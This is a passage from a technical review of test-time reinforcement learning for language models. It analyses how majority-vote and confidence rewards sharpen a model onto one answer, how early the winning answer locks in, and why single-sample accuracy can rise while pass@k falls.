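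This follows if every step reaches the KL optimum, because the optimum multiplies both routes by the same factor. The proof by He and colleagues tracks only the total share of the winning answer, however, and an ordinary gradient step doesn't treat the routes equally. Hwang and Hwang write the plain policy gradient for outcome $i$ as

$$\dot z_i=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $z_i$ is the outcome's logit (its unnormalised log-probability), $\dot z_i$ is the logit's rate of change, and $\bar r$ is the average reward. Two routes with the same reward therefore move at different speeds, and the more common one moves faster.

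In a model with a separate logit for each of the three outcomes and a vote that always picks the same answer, training does not preserve the three-to-one ratio. The common route's share of the winning answer's probability rises from 75 percent to about 94 percent by the time that answer holds 99 percent of the total. A real network has no separate logit for each route, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they give a reason to doubt that training for agreement on answers preserves the mix of methods used to reach them.

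### From votes to confidence

The derivation of π* holds for any fixed reward, so it also covers confidence rewards. Let $H$ be the mean token entropy of a response, $C$ its self-certainty, $T$ its length in tokens and $\pi(y)$ its probability under the current policy. One optimal step multiplies the response's reference probability by these factors before rescaling:

| Reward | Factor |
|---|---|
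| Majority | $e^{1/\beta}$ if its answer won, otherwise 1 |
| Share of the group | $e^{s/\beta}$, where $s$ is the share of its answer |
| Negative token entropy | $e^{-H/\beta}$ |
| Self-certainty | $e^{C/\beta}$ |
| Average log-probability | $\pi(y)^{1/(\beta T)}$ |
| Sequence probability | $e^{\pi(y)/\beta}$ |

The formulas all favor answers the model already prefers, but by very different amounts. With β = 1, a long response with a sequence probability of 0.000035 gets a factor of only 1.000035 from the last formula. Unless the training algorithm rescales the reward, different long responses get almost the same factor.

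He et al. argue that most of these rewards have a property they call reward-confidence monotonicity, which means that a response the policy considers more probable also earns a higher reward. When an update makes a response more likely, it therefore also raises that response's reward, and the advantage of the leading response persists or grows. They present this argument as a proof sketch and exclude self-certainty, which can also be high for an improbable response.

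The property holds exactly for sequence probability, but the other token-level rewards can violate it. Average log-probability can rank a long response above a shorter one that is more probable as a whole, and token entropy can favour an unlikely choice that leads to a confident continuation. For entropy and self-certainty, then, the responses a model "already prefers" are those along which its next-token distributions are concentrated, and these may end in an answer that would lose a vote.

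Rewarding confidence still creates a feedback loop. An update that makes a confident response more likely raises the probabilities of that response's tokens. This usually makes the next-token distributions at each step of the response more concentrated, so the response gets a higher score the next time it is sampled.

### Sharpening as a way to save computation

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "sharpening" in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* to explain how a model can improve by training on its own output, even though this adds no information. They argue that a model can contain good responses that are hard to extract. Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is computationally intractable in the worst case. Training can do this search in advance and store the result in the weights, so that one sample can later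 produce a response that would otherwise take many samples to find.

They call any process sharpening if it tilts a base model toward responses that score higher on a self-reward, a measure of the model's certainty. The theory uses log-probability under the base model as the self-reward. A trained model $\hat\pi$ is (ε, δ)-sharpened if

$$\mathbb{P}_{x}\big[\hat\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)\ge 1-\delta\big]\ge 1-\epsilon$$

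where $y^*(x)$ is the base model's most likely response to prompt $x$, or the set of them if several tie. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, for example, the trained model must give this response at least 80 percent of the probability on at least 90 percent of prompts. Once a single response has more than half the probability, greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, is certain to find it.

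With log-probability as the reward, the KL optimum has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, this squares every probability and rescales, like applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole responses instead of single tokens. Huang and colleagues keep both the reference and the reward tied to the base model, so sharpening is complete only as β goes to zero. In the methods of the last section, the reward changes with the policy. If training resets the reward and the reference to the current policy each round, with β = 1, the exponent on the base model's probabilities goes from 2 to 4 to 8, so sharpening doesn't require a small β.

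Sharpening toward the most likely response can overturn a majority. Suppose six routes to one answer have a probability of 0.10 each, and a single route to another answer has 0.40. The first answer has a majority, with a total of 0.60, so a majority reward would favour it. But squaring each route's probability and rescaling reduces the first answer's total to 0.27, because its probability was spread over several routes, and raises the other answer's to 0.73. Huang and colleagues fit voting into the same framework by changing the self-reward to the total probability of all responses that share a final answer.

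### What sharpening needs from the base model

A learner that can only draw responses from the base model and calculate their probabilities has to draw the best one before it can train toward it. Huang and colleagues measure this difficulty with a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

If the most likely response has a probability of 0.01 on every prompt, the coefficient is 100, which is also the average number of draws needed to get that response. In the worst case, the number of samples any such method needs provably grows at least in proportion to this coefficient. A simple method comes close to that limit by drawing many responses per prompt, keeping the one with the highest probability, and fine-tuning the model on the responses it kept.

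Their reinforcement version solves the KL problem above. It also requires a margin in probability between the most likely response and the next, because two responses with nearly equal probability earn nearly equal rewards, and training can't easily separate them.

Coverage here refers to the response the base model finds most likely. Huang and colleagues tested the separate hypothesis that this response is also a good one, using seven models and six tasks, mostly mathematics and multiple-choice science questions. Picking the most probable of 50 responses beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task they tried, but its advantage over greedy decoding varied. Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of responses grew, either because the model was poor at the task or because the most probable responses were short and skipped the reasoning. Voting generally gave larger gains than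 picking by probability.

They also trained the sharpening into the weights for four combinations of model and dataset. For the small model Phi3.5-Mini, accuracy rose over greedy decoding by 19 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 2 percent on GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems. They chose these four combinations because selecting among samples had already worked well there, and they reported the best checkpoint of each run. The results therefore show that such training can work, but not how often it does.

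Online exploration can remove the dependence on coverage. Huang and colleagues analyse XPO, an algorithm that samples from the policy as it changes and adds a bonus for trying responses whose value is still uncertain. Each response also provides information about others, so XPO can infer where the most likely response lies without first having to sample it from the base model. The number of samples needed then depends on how complex the class of models is. In their example, each response has a known list of $d$ features, and its log-probability is a weighted sum of them, up to a constant. The number of samples needed grows as a power of $d$ with exploration, but can grow exponentially when sampling from the base model.

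Huang and colleagues call this example quite stylised, and the guarantee still needs the margin. Even with the bonus, the learner is still searching for the response that the base model rates highest, so if the base model prefers a wrong solution, better exploration finds that solution sooner.

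## How early does training settle on one answer?

On average, a majority reward favours the leading answer. But each update depends on the responses the policy happens to produce, and when two answers start with similar probabilities, the runner-up wins many of the votes. A few such votes in a row can put it in front, and the reward then widens its lead. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) calculate how often this happens. In their experiments, a question locks into the first answer whose probability reaches 0.95.

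### A few lucky votes

Suppose answer A has a probability of 0.52 and answer B has 0.48. A's lead in log-odds is log(0.52/0.48), or 0.080. If a coin toss settles ties, B still wins 46 percent of votes with eight responses. When the winner of a vote has a share $f$ of the group, the update moves the log-odds toward it by

$$2\eta f(1-f)$$

where η is the effective step, the learning rate times a factor for how strongly the model's parameters affect the gap between the two answers. (The formula assumes a separate logit for each answer and an advantage equal to the reward minus the group mean.) With η = 0.1, a vote of five to three moves the log-odds by 0.047, so two such votes for B are enough to put it ahead.

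The average vote increases A's lead by 0.003, while the standard deviation from vote to vote is 0.045, about 14 times as large. At first, then, the lead changes mostly by chance. As the lead grows, the average increase grows too but the standard deviation does not, so chance matters less.

Early votes also have more effect because later updates amplify them. With η = 0.1, updates on average double a small lead about every 17 steps, so a chance vote at the start has twice the eventual effect of one cast 17 steps later. About 90 percent of the variance that determines which answer wins comes from the first 28 steps.

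### The lock-in law

Let $\zeta_0$ be the leader's initial lead in log-odds. Hwang and colleagues prove that, for small steps and a separate logit for each answer,

$$P(\text{runner-up wins})\approx\Phi^{c}\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\sqrt{\eta}\,\bar\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{c}(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The constant $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes, with later votes discounted because training has less time to amplify them. For two answers and groups of eight, it is 0.492.

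In the example, the ratio is 0.080/(0.316 × 0.492), or 0.51, which gives B a 30 percent chance of winning. With η = 0.01, B's chance falls to 5 percent. Smaller steps make the outcome depend on more votes, so random variation in the votes averages out.

Hwang and colleagues illustrate the law with a simulated question that has ten options, two of which are close together in the lead. With groups of eight and η = 0.02, the runner-up wins about 30 percent of runs. In 90 percent of 4,000 simulated runs, the lead changes for the last time long before the typical run reaches lock-in.

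The formula is exact only as η approaches zero, but the error is small at moderate step sizes. From one starting point with two answers, the formula gives 15.9 percent, while the exact probability is 15.7 percent at η = 0.1 and 14.3 percent at η = 1.

Answers that start clearly behind the two leaders never win in the small-step limit. If three or more answers start nearly level at the top, each one's chance of winning is the probability that its starting logit plus independent normal noise is the highest.

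### How shared parameters shift the odds

In a neural network, every logit depends on the same parameters, so an update that lowers one answer's logit also changes the others. Hwang and colleagues use the term "spillover" for the effect of lower-ranked answers on the gap between the top two.

Suppose answers B and D lead on a multiple-choice question and C trails. C rarely wins a vote, so training keeps pushing it down. If the parameters that support C also support D, this pushes D down too, and B gains on D without winning any more votes. B and D can also both gain at C's expense, in which case the one whose logit responds more strongly to its own updates gains more.

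When answers start exactly tied, the pushes from the votes cancel on average, but the spillover does not, because it tends to push in the same direction at each step. The spillover can therefore let the runner-up win unless the leader starts far enough ahead.

The size of the spillover depends on the kernel, a matrix $K=JJ^{\top}$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the answer logits with respect to the trainable parameters. The entry $K_{ab}$ gives how much an update that raises answer $b$ also raises answer $a$. With the kernel held at its value before training, the closed form is

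$$P_{\text{lin}}=\Phi^{c}\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0+B_K}{\sqrt{\eta}\,\bar\sigma_K}\right),\qquad B_K=\int_0^\infty \psi_K(t)\,e^{-\mathcal I(t)}\,dt$$

Here $\psi_K(t)$ is the average spillover at time $t$, where time is the number of steps multiplied by η, and $e^{-\mathcal I(t)}$ discounts later pushes. $B_K$ is the accumulated spillover, which is positive when it helps the leader and negative when it helps the runner-up. The noise constant $\bar\sigma_K$ includes the extra noise that passes through the kernel. The starting logits, the kernel, the step size and the group size determine all these quantities.

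For one three-answer kernel, Hwang and colleagues find $B_K=-0.083$ and $\bar\sigma_K=0.467$ when the third answer starts with a probability of 0.20. If the leader starts at 0.41 and the runner-up at 0.39, the gap in log probability is 0.05. With η = 0.01, the runner-up then has a 76 percent chance of winning under the closed form, compared with 14 percent under the law for separate logits.

Reducing the step η makes this difference larger, because the noise term shrinks with the square root of η while $B_K$ stays the same. With very small steps, which answer wins is nearly certain, and the spillover can make it the one that started second.

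### Predictions made before training

Hwang and colleagues tested the theory on the ten-option questions in MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 questions each, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The prompt ended just before the answer letter, so the model wrote no reasoning and its policy was a probability distribution over ten letters. Most runs trained the model on a single question until one letter's probability reached 0.95.

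The sample excluded questions on which one letter already had a probability of 0.95 or more and deliberately included at least 50 on which the leading letter was wrong and the runner-up was right, so it was not random. For the smaller Qwen model, there were 113 questions of the second kind.

Before each run, they measured the kernel and simulated training 2,000 times with that kernel held fixed. They used the share of simulations that the leader lost as their prediction. They saved the predictions, statistical tests and code with cryptographic hashes, and checked after training that no file had changed. For the smaller Qwen model, they added the tests of these simulations only after the law without spillover failed in a first round of runs. Those tests therefore use later runs with new learning rates and group sizes.

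The comparison was a logistic model that used the leader's starting lead, the largest starting probability and the starting entropy to predict whether the leader would win. It had an advantage because it was fitted to actual outcomes on half the questions, then used to predict the other half. The Brier score is the mean squared error of such forecasts, so lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25.

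| Model | Runs | Simulation before training | Fitted logistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2,002 | 0.149 | 0.224 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 917 | 0.143 | 0.227 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 418 | 0.117 | 0.183 |

These scores exclude runs in which the leader's simulated chance of losing was below 1 percent or above 99 percent, so they cover the less predictable cases.

The logistic model had no information about the kernel, which probably explains much of the difference. On the smaller Qwen model's runs where the two leaders were expected to stay in the lead, the closed form scored 0.146 and the simulation 0.144. The law without spillover scored 0.243, hardly better than a constant forecast of 50 percent. Hwang and colleagues finalized the code for the closed form before comparing its predictions with the outcomes, but they didn't compute those predictions before training.

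Using the closed form also requires checking that no third answer will catch up with the two leaders. In runs that failed this check and had at least three close letters, a letter outside the starting top two won 31 to 61 percent of the time. The simulation predicted these frequencies fairly well.

The predicted probabilities ranked the runs better than they matched actual frequencies. They were somewhat too extreme for the two smaller models and not extreme enough for the 7-billion-parameter model. Hwang and colleagues do not claim that the probabilities are calibrated.

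On the questions where the smaller Qwen model's most common answer was wrong and its second most common was right, the correct answer won 19 percent of runs with groups of four, 15 percent with groups of eight and 12 percent with groups of 32. Smaller groups make the vote noisier, which gave the correct answer a better chance on these questions, but the same noise can also make a correct answer lose when it starts in the lead.

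### Training many questions together

Ordinary training updates the same parameters for many questions at once, so one question's votes also affect which answer wins on another. In sets of two questions, about 80 percent of the initial change in a question's gap came from its own votes, compared with only 8 percent in sets of 64. The starting leader won 68 percent of the time in these larger sets, and 83 percent when the model was trained on each of the same questions alone. A simulation that included the effects of questions on each other had predicted 67 percent for the larger sets.

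Ding studies the same coupling and derives a size threshold for collapse across many problems. In the MMLU-Pro runs, some of the coupling may come from the answer letters, since questions trained together settled on the same letter more often than those trained separately. This effect could be weaker for mathematics problems, which rarely share a final answer.

Hwang and colleagues also continued training on 14 sets of 64 questions for 300 steps, once with each of two optimisers. None of the 1,792 decided questions, counted separately for each set and optimiser, later changed its winning answer. Voting makes such a change unlikely. If the winning answer has a probability of 0.95 and a single rival has the rest, the rival wins or ties fewer than one in 2,500 votes among eight responses. In about two thirds of groups, all eight responses agree, so the question's own votes produce no update.

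### What the frozen kernel leaves out

The closed form and the simulations treat the kernel as constant, but it grows during training, mostly after training has settled on an answer. By the time 90 percent of the winning answers were settled, the kernel had grown by at most 17 percent in sets of up to 16 questions and 41 percent in sets of 64. The theory is therefore more accurate about which answer wins than about when training settles on it. The smaller Qwen model settled in about 65 percent of the predicted number of steps, and the Llama model in about half.

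The theory also leaves out momentum, which many optimisers use to carry part of earlier updates into later ones. In paired runs, momentum reduced the leader's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points, although the frozen-kernel simulation predicted no change.

Single-token answers are the larger restriction. A free-form mathematics answer usually follows hundreds of tokens of reasoning, and many different lines of reasoning can lead to it, so its probability is not a simple function of one logit. The experiments also had no clipping, KL penalty or exploration term. The results are good evidence for how lock-in works in this simple setting, but the formula can't yet predict the outcome of an ordinary TTRL run.

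### The early window in mathematics training

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems through TTRL training using full reasoning responses. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B, with 64 responses per vote. On problems that ended badly, the correct answer often won votes early in training and then almost disappeared. They call this early period the correct-answer extinction window.

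The clearest case is the Llama model on MATH-500. Among the problems that ended up degraded or always wrong, the correct answer received about 58 percent of votes at the start and almost none by the final third of training. The window lasted for roughly the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on the harder AIME problems.

Lin and colleagues also tracked the flip rate, the fraction of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. In the Llama model's MATH-500 run, the correct answer made up 41.1 percent of samples while the flip rate was high, and 3.3 percent after the rate fell. Their method, TTRL-Guard, uses the flip rate to decide when to intervene because it fell before accuracy visibly dropped and can be computed without known answers. But the flip rate also falls when the model settles on correct answers, so a drop alone isn't enough to identify an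 error.

Lin and colleagues counted a problem as degraded only if its accuracy started at 50 percent or more and fell by over 20 percentage points, so the curve was bound to show some decline. The more informative results are how often the correct answer won at first and how early it stopped winning.

The definition also means that the correct answer to a degraded problem usually starts as the majority and later becomes a minority. Sampling noise on a single problem would rarely reverse such a lead. If two answers start at 0.60 and 0.40, with groups of eight and η = 0.1, the lock-in law gives the runner-up less than a 1 percent chance of winning. The effective step size in the TTRL runs is unknown, but updates from other problems are a plausible additional cause of these reversals. Lin and colleagues did not separate their effect from that of sampling noise.

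They also describe a wrong answer as irreversibly locked in once it has more than half the responses. The lock-in law suggests a more gradual transition, since an answer with a 0.52 share of responses can still lose 30 percent of the time. Their observation that degraded problems rarely recover fits a later stage, when the wrong answer has a large lead.

The window hardly appears when a model starts with almost no correct answers, because it has few to lose, or when it already solves most problems. Lin and colleagues find the window most relevant for intervention when initial accuracy is between about 30 and 70 percent.

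## What range of answers and solutions is lost?

Once a problem has locked in, the policy solves it almost always or almost never. Training can therefore raise single-sample accuracy while reducing the number of problems the model can solve given many attempts.

### Why pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

Suppose model A solves each of 100 problems with probability 0.3, while model B solves 50 of them with probability 0.9 and never solves the other 50.

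| Model | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.495 | 0.50 |

Model B is better with one sample, but Model A is slightly ahead with two and solves nearly twice as many problems with eight.

A problem with success probability $p$ adds $p$ to the pass@1 total and $1-(1-p)^k$ to the pass@k total, before averaging over problems. The second expression rises steeply when $p$ is near zero and then flattens. Raising $p$ from 0.3 to 0.9 adds 0.6 to the pass@1 total but only 0.06 to the pass@8 total, because eight samples already contained a correct answer 94 percent of the time. Lowering $p$ from 0.3 to zero subtracts 0.3 from the pass@1 total and 0.94 from the pass@8 total. Moving from model A to model B makes the first change on 50 problems and the second on another 50.

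A majority reward tends to make both changes, because it usually raises $p$ on problems where the correct answer leads the vote and lowers it where a wrong answer leads. In the limit, every problem has a success probability of 0 or 1, so pass@k equals pass@1 for every k. The gap between pass@k and pass@1 therefore roughly measures how many problems the model still solves only some of the time.

### What plain TTRL removes

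Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, measured both scores before and after training with plain TTRL, which served as the baseline for their own method, EVOL-RL. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on three sets of problems without answers: the MATH training set, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. They then tested each model on five benchmarks with 32 responses per problem. Their results average out as follows, in percent:

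| Model | Trained on | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | nothing | 31.3 | 62.6 |
| | MATH training set | 34.7 | 59.1 |
| | MATH-500 | 36.1 | 57.8 |
| | AIME 2024 | 34.8 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | nothing | 31.5 | 65.5 |
| | MATH training set | 41.0 | 63.1 |
| | MATH-500 | 42.9 | 65.9 |
| | AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 55.1 |

Across 30 comparisons with the base models (three training sets, two models and five benchmarks), pass@1 rose in 28 and pass@16 fell in 24. The main exception is the 8-billion-parameter model trained on MATH-500, whose score rose on four of the five benchmarks, so a majority reward doesn't always reduce pass@16.

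The loss was greatest after training on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. On those same problems, the smaller model's pass@1 rose from 10.0 to 16.7 percent while its pass@16 fell from 32.4 to 16.7 percent. The two scores can be equal only if the model solves each problem either every time or never. It had therefore come to solve five of the 30 problems in all 32 responses and the other 25 in none. The larger model ended at 20.0 percent on both scores, or six problems. (These figures don't show whether the wrong answers to the remaining problems still varied.)

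Training on MATH-500 had a similar effect, shrinking the smaller model's gap between pass@1 and pass@16 on those problems from 22.2 to 3.9 points. On AIME 2025, which it hadn't trained on, the gap fell only from 24.5 to 22.7 points. But narrowing can spread to problems outside the training set. After training on AIME 2024, the gap on AIME 2025 fell to 13.9 points, and pass@1 and pass@16 were both lower than before training.

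Results on GPQA, one of the five benchmarks, overstate the loss of real solutions. Its science questions have four options each, so random guessing would give a pass@16 of 99 percent. A model that stops guessing loses pass@16 without losing any ability to work out an answer. Excluding GPQA reduces the larger model's average loss after training on the MATH training set from 2.3 points to 0.2, but the average loss after training on AIME 2024 is still about 10 points for either model.

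In contrast, He and colleagues concluded that TTRL enables a model to solve a broader range of problems, because two TTRL-trained models were more accurate with a single sample than their base models were with a vote of 1,024 samples. This result shows that training did more than store the base model's votes in the weights. But maj@k leaves out problems that the base model solves in only a minority of its responses, so showing that the range is broader requires comparing pass@k.

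Training can also make a model fail on problems that it could previously solve by majority vote. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC, another set of competition problems. Training on majority votes led the model to solve some new problems, but it failed on others that its initial vote had solved. The paper attributes these failures to repeated rewards for wrong majority answers.

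### Final answers, solution routes and tokens

Pass@k counts only correct answers, so it is an incomplete measure of variety. The average majority reward measures variety in final answers more directly, because it is the share of responses that agree with the most common answer in their group. He and colleagues trained several Qwen models on DAPO-17k, a large set of mathematics problems. For the base and general instruction-tuned models, this average reached 1.0 by step 180, meaning that all responses to each problem gave the same final answer. Under the same reward, models with earlier specialised mathematics training or strong supervised fine-tuning stayed between 0.3 and 0.6, so their answers remained much more varied.

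The evidence on solution routes is weaker. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, tracked the standard deviation of response length in two runs with a training objective designed to improve pass@k. In the run with known answers, it stayed between 800 and 1,500 tokens. In the run with majority answers, it started at a similar level but shrank to between 400 and 650 tokens before pass@k fell. They interpret this as different ways of solving a problem turning into repetitive templates. That is plausible, but length is an unreliable sign of the route taken, since different routes can have the same length and one route can be written at many lengths. Counting distinct strategies, as *Poly-EPO* does, would be a better test.

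The effect on next-token choices depends on the reward. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the MATH training set with self-certainty as the reward. Average token entropy fell from 2.4 to 0.08 by step 60. An entropy of 2.4 is equal to that of an even choice among 11 tokens, while 0.08 leaves almost no choice. Responses shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100. Zhao and colleagues report that after a few updates with negative entropy as the reward, their model produced the same character whatever the prompt.

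Agreement rewards do not have a consistent effect on token entropy. In the TTRL runs of Zhou and colleagues, entropy dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. When Joarder and colleagues rewarded each answer based on the share of the group that gave it, entropy rose late in the run and responses grew longer, while the extracted answers collapsed into one dominant cluster. Each of their curves comes from a single run, but the result adds to the evidence from Wu and colleagues that a model can become less certain about its next token while its final answers become more uniform.

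Restoring token entropy also may not restore the lost solutions. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compares language models trained with GRPO for command-line tasks. One model had higher token entropy and a higher pass@16 than another. Raising the second model's temperature from 0.6 to 0.64 matched its entropy to the first, but its pass@k changed by at most 0.7 points for every k tested, and it solved no additional task. A third model had the highest entropy but a lower pass@16 than the first. These were agent tasks, not mathematics, but the problem is general because entropy also rises when a model varies its wording or its mistakes.

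### How much comes from reinforcement learning itself?

Training with verified rewards can also narrow a model's outputs. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. They found that models trained with verified rewards had higher pass@k than their base models when k was small, but lower pass@k when k was large. In terms of the example above, training had moved the models from A toward B. *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026) still treats this narrowing as a problem, and proposes planning different approaches before the model starts solving.

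Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the accompanying loss of entropy in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Across their runs, accuracy $R$ and policy entropy $H$ followed the relation

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Accuracy rises as entropy falls, and it can't exceed $b-a$, the value at zero entropy. Joarder and colleagues cite their finding that about 94 percent of the entropy loss happens early in training, with a tiny fraction of tokens responsible for much of it.

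Some narrowing therefore comes from reinforcement learning itself. To find out how much the intrinsic reward adds, an experiment has to train the same model with both kinds of reward. Li, Shan and colleagues did this, and report these averages over six benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | Reward | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | none | 31.3 | 63.3 |
| | verified | 45.6 | 70.2 |
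| | majority | 32.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | none | 31.1 | 66.1 |
| | verified | 50.6 | 74.2 |
| | majority | 38.2 | 59.5 |

The verified reward raised average pass@16 by 7 to 8 points. The majority reward lowered it by 7 to 12 points, with declines on all six benchmarks for both models. The loss at 16 samples in this experiment therefore came from the majority reward, not from reinforcement learning in general. This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, because a model can outperform its base model at 16 samples and underperform it at several hundred.

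However, the table probably overstates the typical difference. Li, Shan and colleagues attribute TTRL's low pass@16 to a collapse late in training, so an earlier checkpoint might have kept more variety. Like Zhou and colleagues, they also used plain TTRL as the baseline for their own method, which gave them less reason to tune it carefully. The two rewards can have similar effects in a short run. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports a pass@64 of 0.862 with the majority reward and 0.855 with the verified reward on the hardest MATH-500 problems after ten training steps.

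Entropy also falls faster under the majority reward than under the verified reward. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k with each reward and tracked token entropy and accuracy. Early in training, the model trained with the majority reward was at least as accurate on three benchmarks, but its entropy was dropping faster. If accuracy depended only on entropy, as in the formula from Cui and colleagues, and the constants were the same for both rewards, equal accuracy would mean equal entropy. The majority reward apparently reduced entropy more for the same accuracy.

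The covariance between log-probability and advantage suggests why. Joarder and colleagues, following Cui and colleagues, calculate each token's contribution as

$$\big(\log\pi(y_i)-\overline{\log\pi}\big)\big(A_i-\bar A\big)$$

where $\pi(y_i)$ is the token's probability, $A_i$ is its advantage and the bars denote averages over the batch. When likely tokens also have high advantages, the average of this product is positive, and the update tends to reduce entropy.

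The same calculation works for final answers if each answer is treated as a single token. In the earlier group, four responses end in 12, three in the correct answer 15, and one in 9. If these shares are used as probabilities, the covariance with the majority reward is 0.28, so the update reduces entropy. With the verified reward it is −0.005, so entropy hardly changes, because the update moves probability from the leading answer to the runner-up. If 15 had been the leading answer, the two rewards would have been identical and reduced entropy equally. On this account, the majority reward's extra entropy loss comes from problems on which the majority is wrong.

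The difference is larger on hard problems. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.02, about 85 percent of groups of eight contain no correct response. With a verified reward, such a group produces no update. A majority reward still reinforces the most common wrong answer and makes the others less likely, including any correct response that appears in another group. Verified training mostly leaves the model's answers to such a problem unchanged until the model finds a solution, while majority training may remove the solution before then. Extra samples help most on these problems, which may be why the loss is so large on the AIME sets.

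### What later selection and training can no longer find

Many systems generate several responses and then choose one with a separate program, such as a test suite for code, a proof checker, or a second model that scores solutions. Pass@k is the accuracy such a system would reach with k responses and a perfect selector, which can succeed only if at least one of the responses is correct.

Suppose training lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.1 to 0.001. Before training, 16 samples have an 81 percent chance of including that answer at least once. After training, the chance is less than 2 percent, and raising it back to 81 percent would take nearly 1,700 samples.

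Which model is better can therefore depend on how it will be used. On AIME 2024, the smaller model in Zhou and colleagues' experiments answered more problems correctly with one sample after TTRL training than before, so the trained version was better for a user who wanted a single answer and couldn't check it. With 16 samples and a perfect checker, the base model would have solved about twice as many problems as the trained one. Real checkers make mistakes, which reduces the base model's advantage.

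A model narrowed by an intrinsic reward might also be a worse starting point for later training with verified rewards, but no published experiment seems to test this directly. A direct test would give the same training with verified rewards to a base model and to a copy first trained with an intrinsic reward, then compare the results.

Sharpening could make a model learn more slowly or faster in later training. A group of eight responses produces an update when it mixes correct and incorrect ones. If sharpening lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.1 to 0.001, the share of mixed groups falls from 57 percent to less than 1 percent. But training on other problems can also make a rare correct answer more common. If its probability rises from 0.02 to 0.3, the share of mixed groups rises from 15 to 94 percent, and the sharpened model would learn faster on that problem.

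The closest evidence comes from a two-stage experiment by Li, Shan and colleagues. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base with their own method, which rewards variety, then removed that reward and trained only for pass@1. The second stage raised average pass@1 on three benchmarks from 46.6 to 50.5 percent, compared with 48.0 percent for a model trained with verified rewards. This suggests that variety kept in the first stage can be useful in the second. But the comparison doesn't include a plain TTRL model given the same second stage, so how much an already narrowed model would have gained is unknown.

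## When does accuracy improve?

Training on majority votes improves accuracy on a problem when the policy gives the correct answer more often than any other answer, even if that is less than half the time. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.40 and two wrong answers have 0.30 each. The policy is wrong 60 percent of the time, but a large vote will usually pick the correct answer, and the reward then moves its probability toward 1. If the correct answer has 0.30 and a wrong one has 0.40, the reward moves the correct answer's probability toward 0.

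Small groups of responses add voting errors even when the correct answer is the most likely one. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 40 percent of the time and each of two wrong answers 30 percent of the time. With ties broken at random, the correct answer wins 48 percent of votes among eight responses and about three quarters of votes among 64. Each wrong answer wins 26 percent of the eight-response votes, so the average update still favours the correct answer. But the two wrong answers together win more than half of these votes, and the first few votes can decide which answer comes to dominate.

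### From one problem to a whole test

Accuracy on a whole test can rise even if training lowers it on many of the problems. Suppose that on 60 of 100 problems, the policy gives the correct answer 40 percent of the time, more often than any other answer. On the other 40, it gives the correct answer 30 percent of the time, and a wrong answer is more common. Its overall accuracy is 36 percent. If training makes the policy always give its most common answer to each problem, accuracy rises to 60 percent, because it gains 60 percentage points on each of the 60 problems and loses only 30 on each of the other 40. With these starting percentages, overall accuracy rises whenever the correct answer is the most common one on more than a third of the problems.

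If training on one problem doesn't affect the others, accuracy after lock-in equals the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples before training (maj@k for large k). The possible gain is therefore maj@k minus pass@1. It is small when the model already answers consistently, and can be negative when the model's most common answers are mostly wrong.

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how an answer's frequency relates to its correctness, using 64 responses from Qwen2.5-3B to each MATH-500 problem. Frequent answers were generally correct and rare ones were mostly wrong. Answers of moderate frequency could be either, so the most common answer is a much less reliable training target when its share is only moderate.

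Confidence rewards have a similar condition. The survey by Yang and colleagues gives two requirements for entropy minimisation. The base model must already put useful probability on good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the problems in question. With GRPO, this correlation has to hold among responses to the same problem, because the algorithm subtracts the mean reward of those responses. If a model is confident on easy problems and less confident on hard ones, its confidence will correlate with accuracy across the test. That won't help training if the model is more confident in its wrong responses to each hard problem than in its right ones.

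### Scores before and after training

Zuo and colleagues report that TTRL improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 211 percent on AIME 2024. In absolute terms, its score rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent, or from about four problems to twelve out of 30. Some of their other results, in percent, are:

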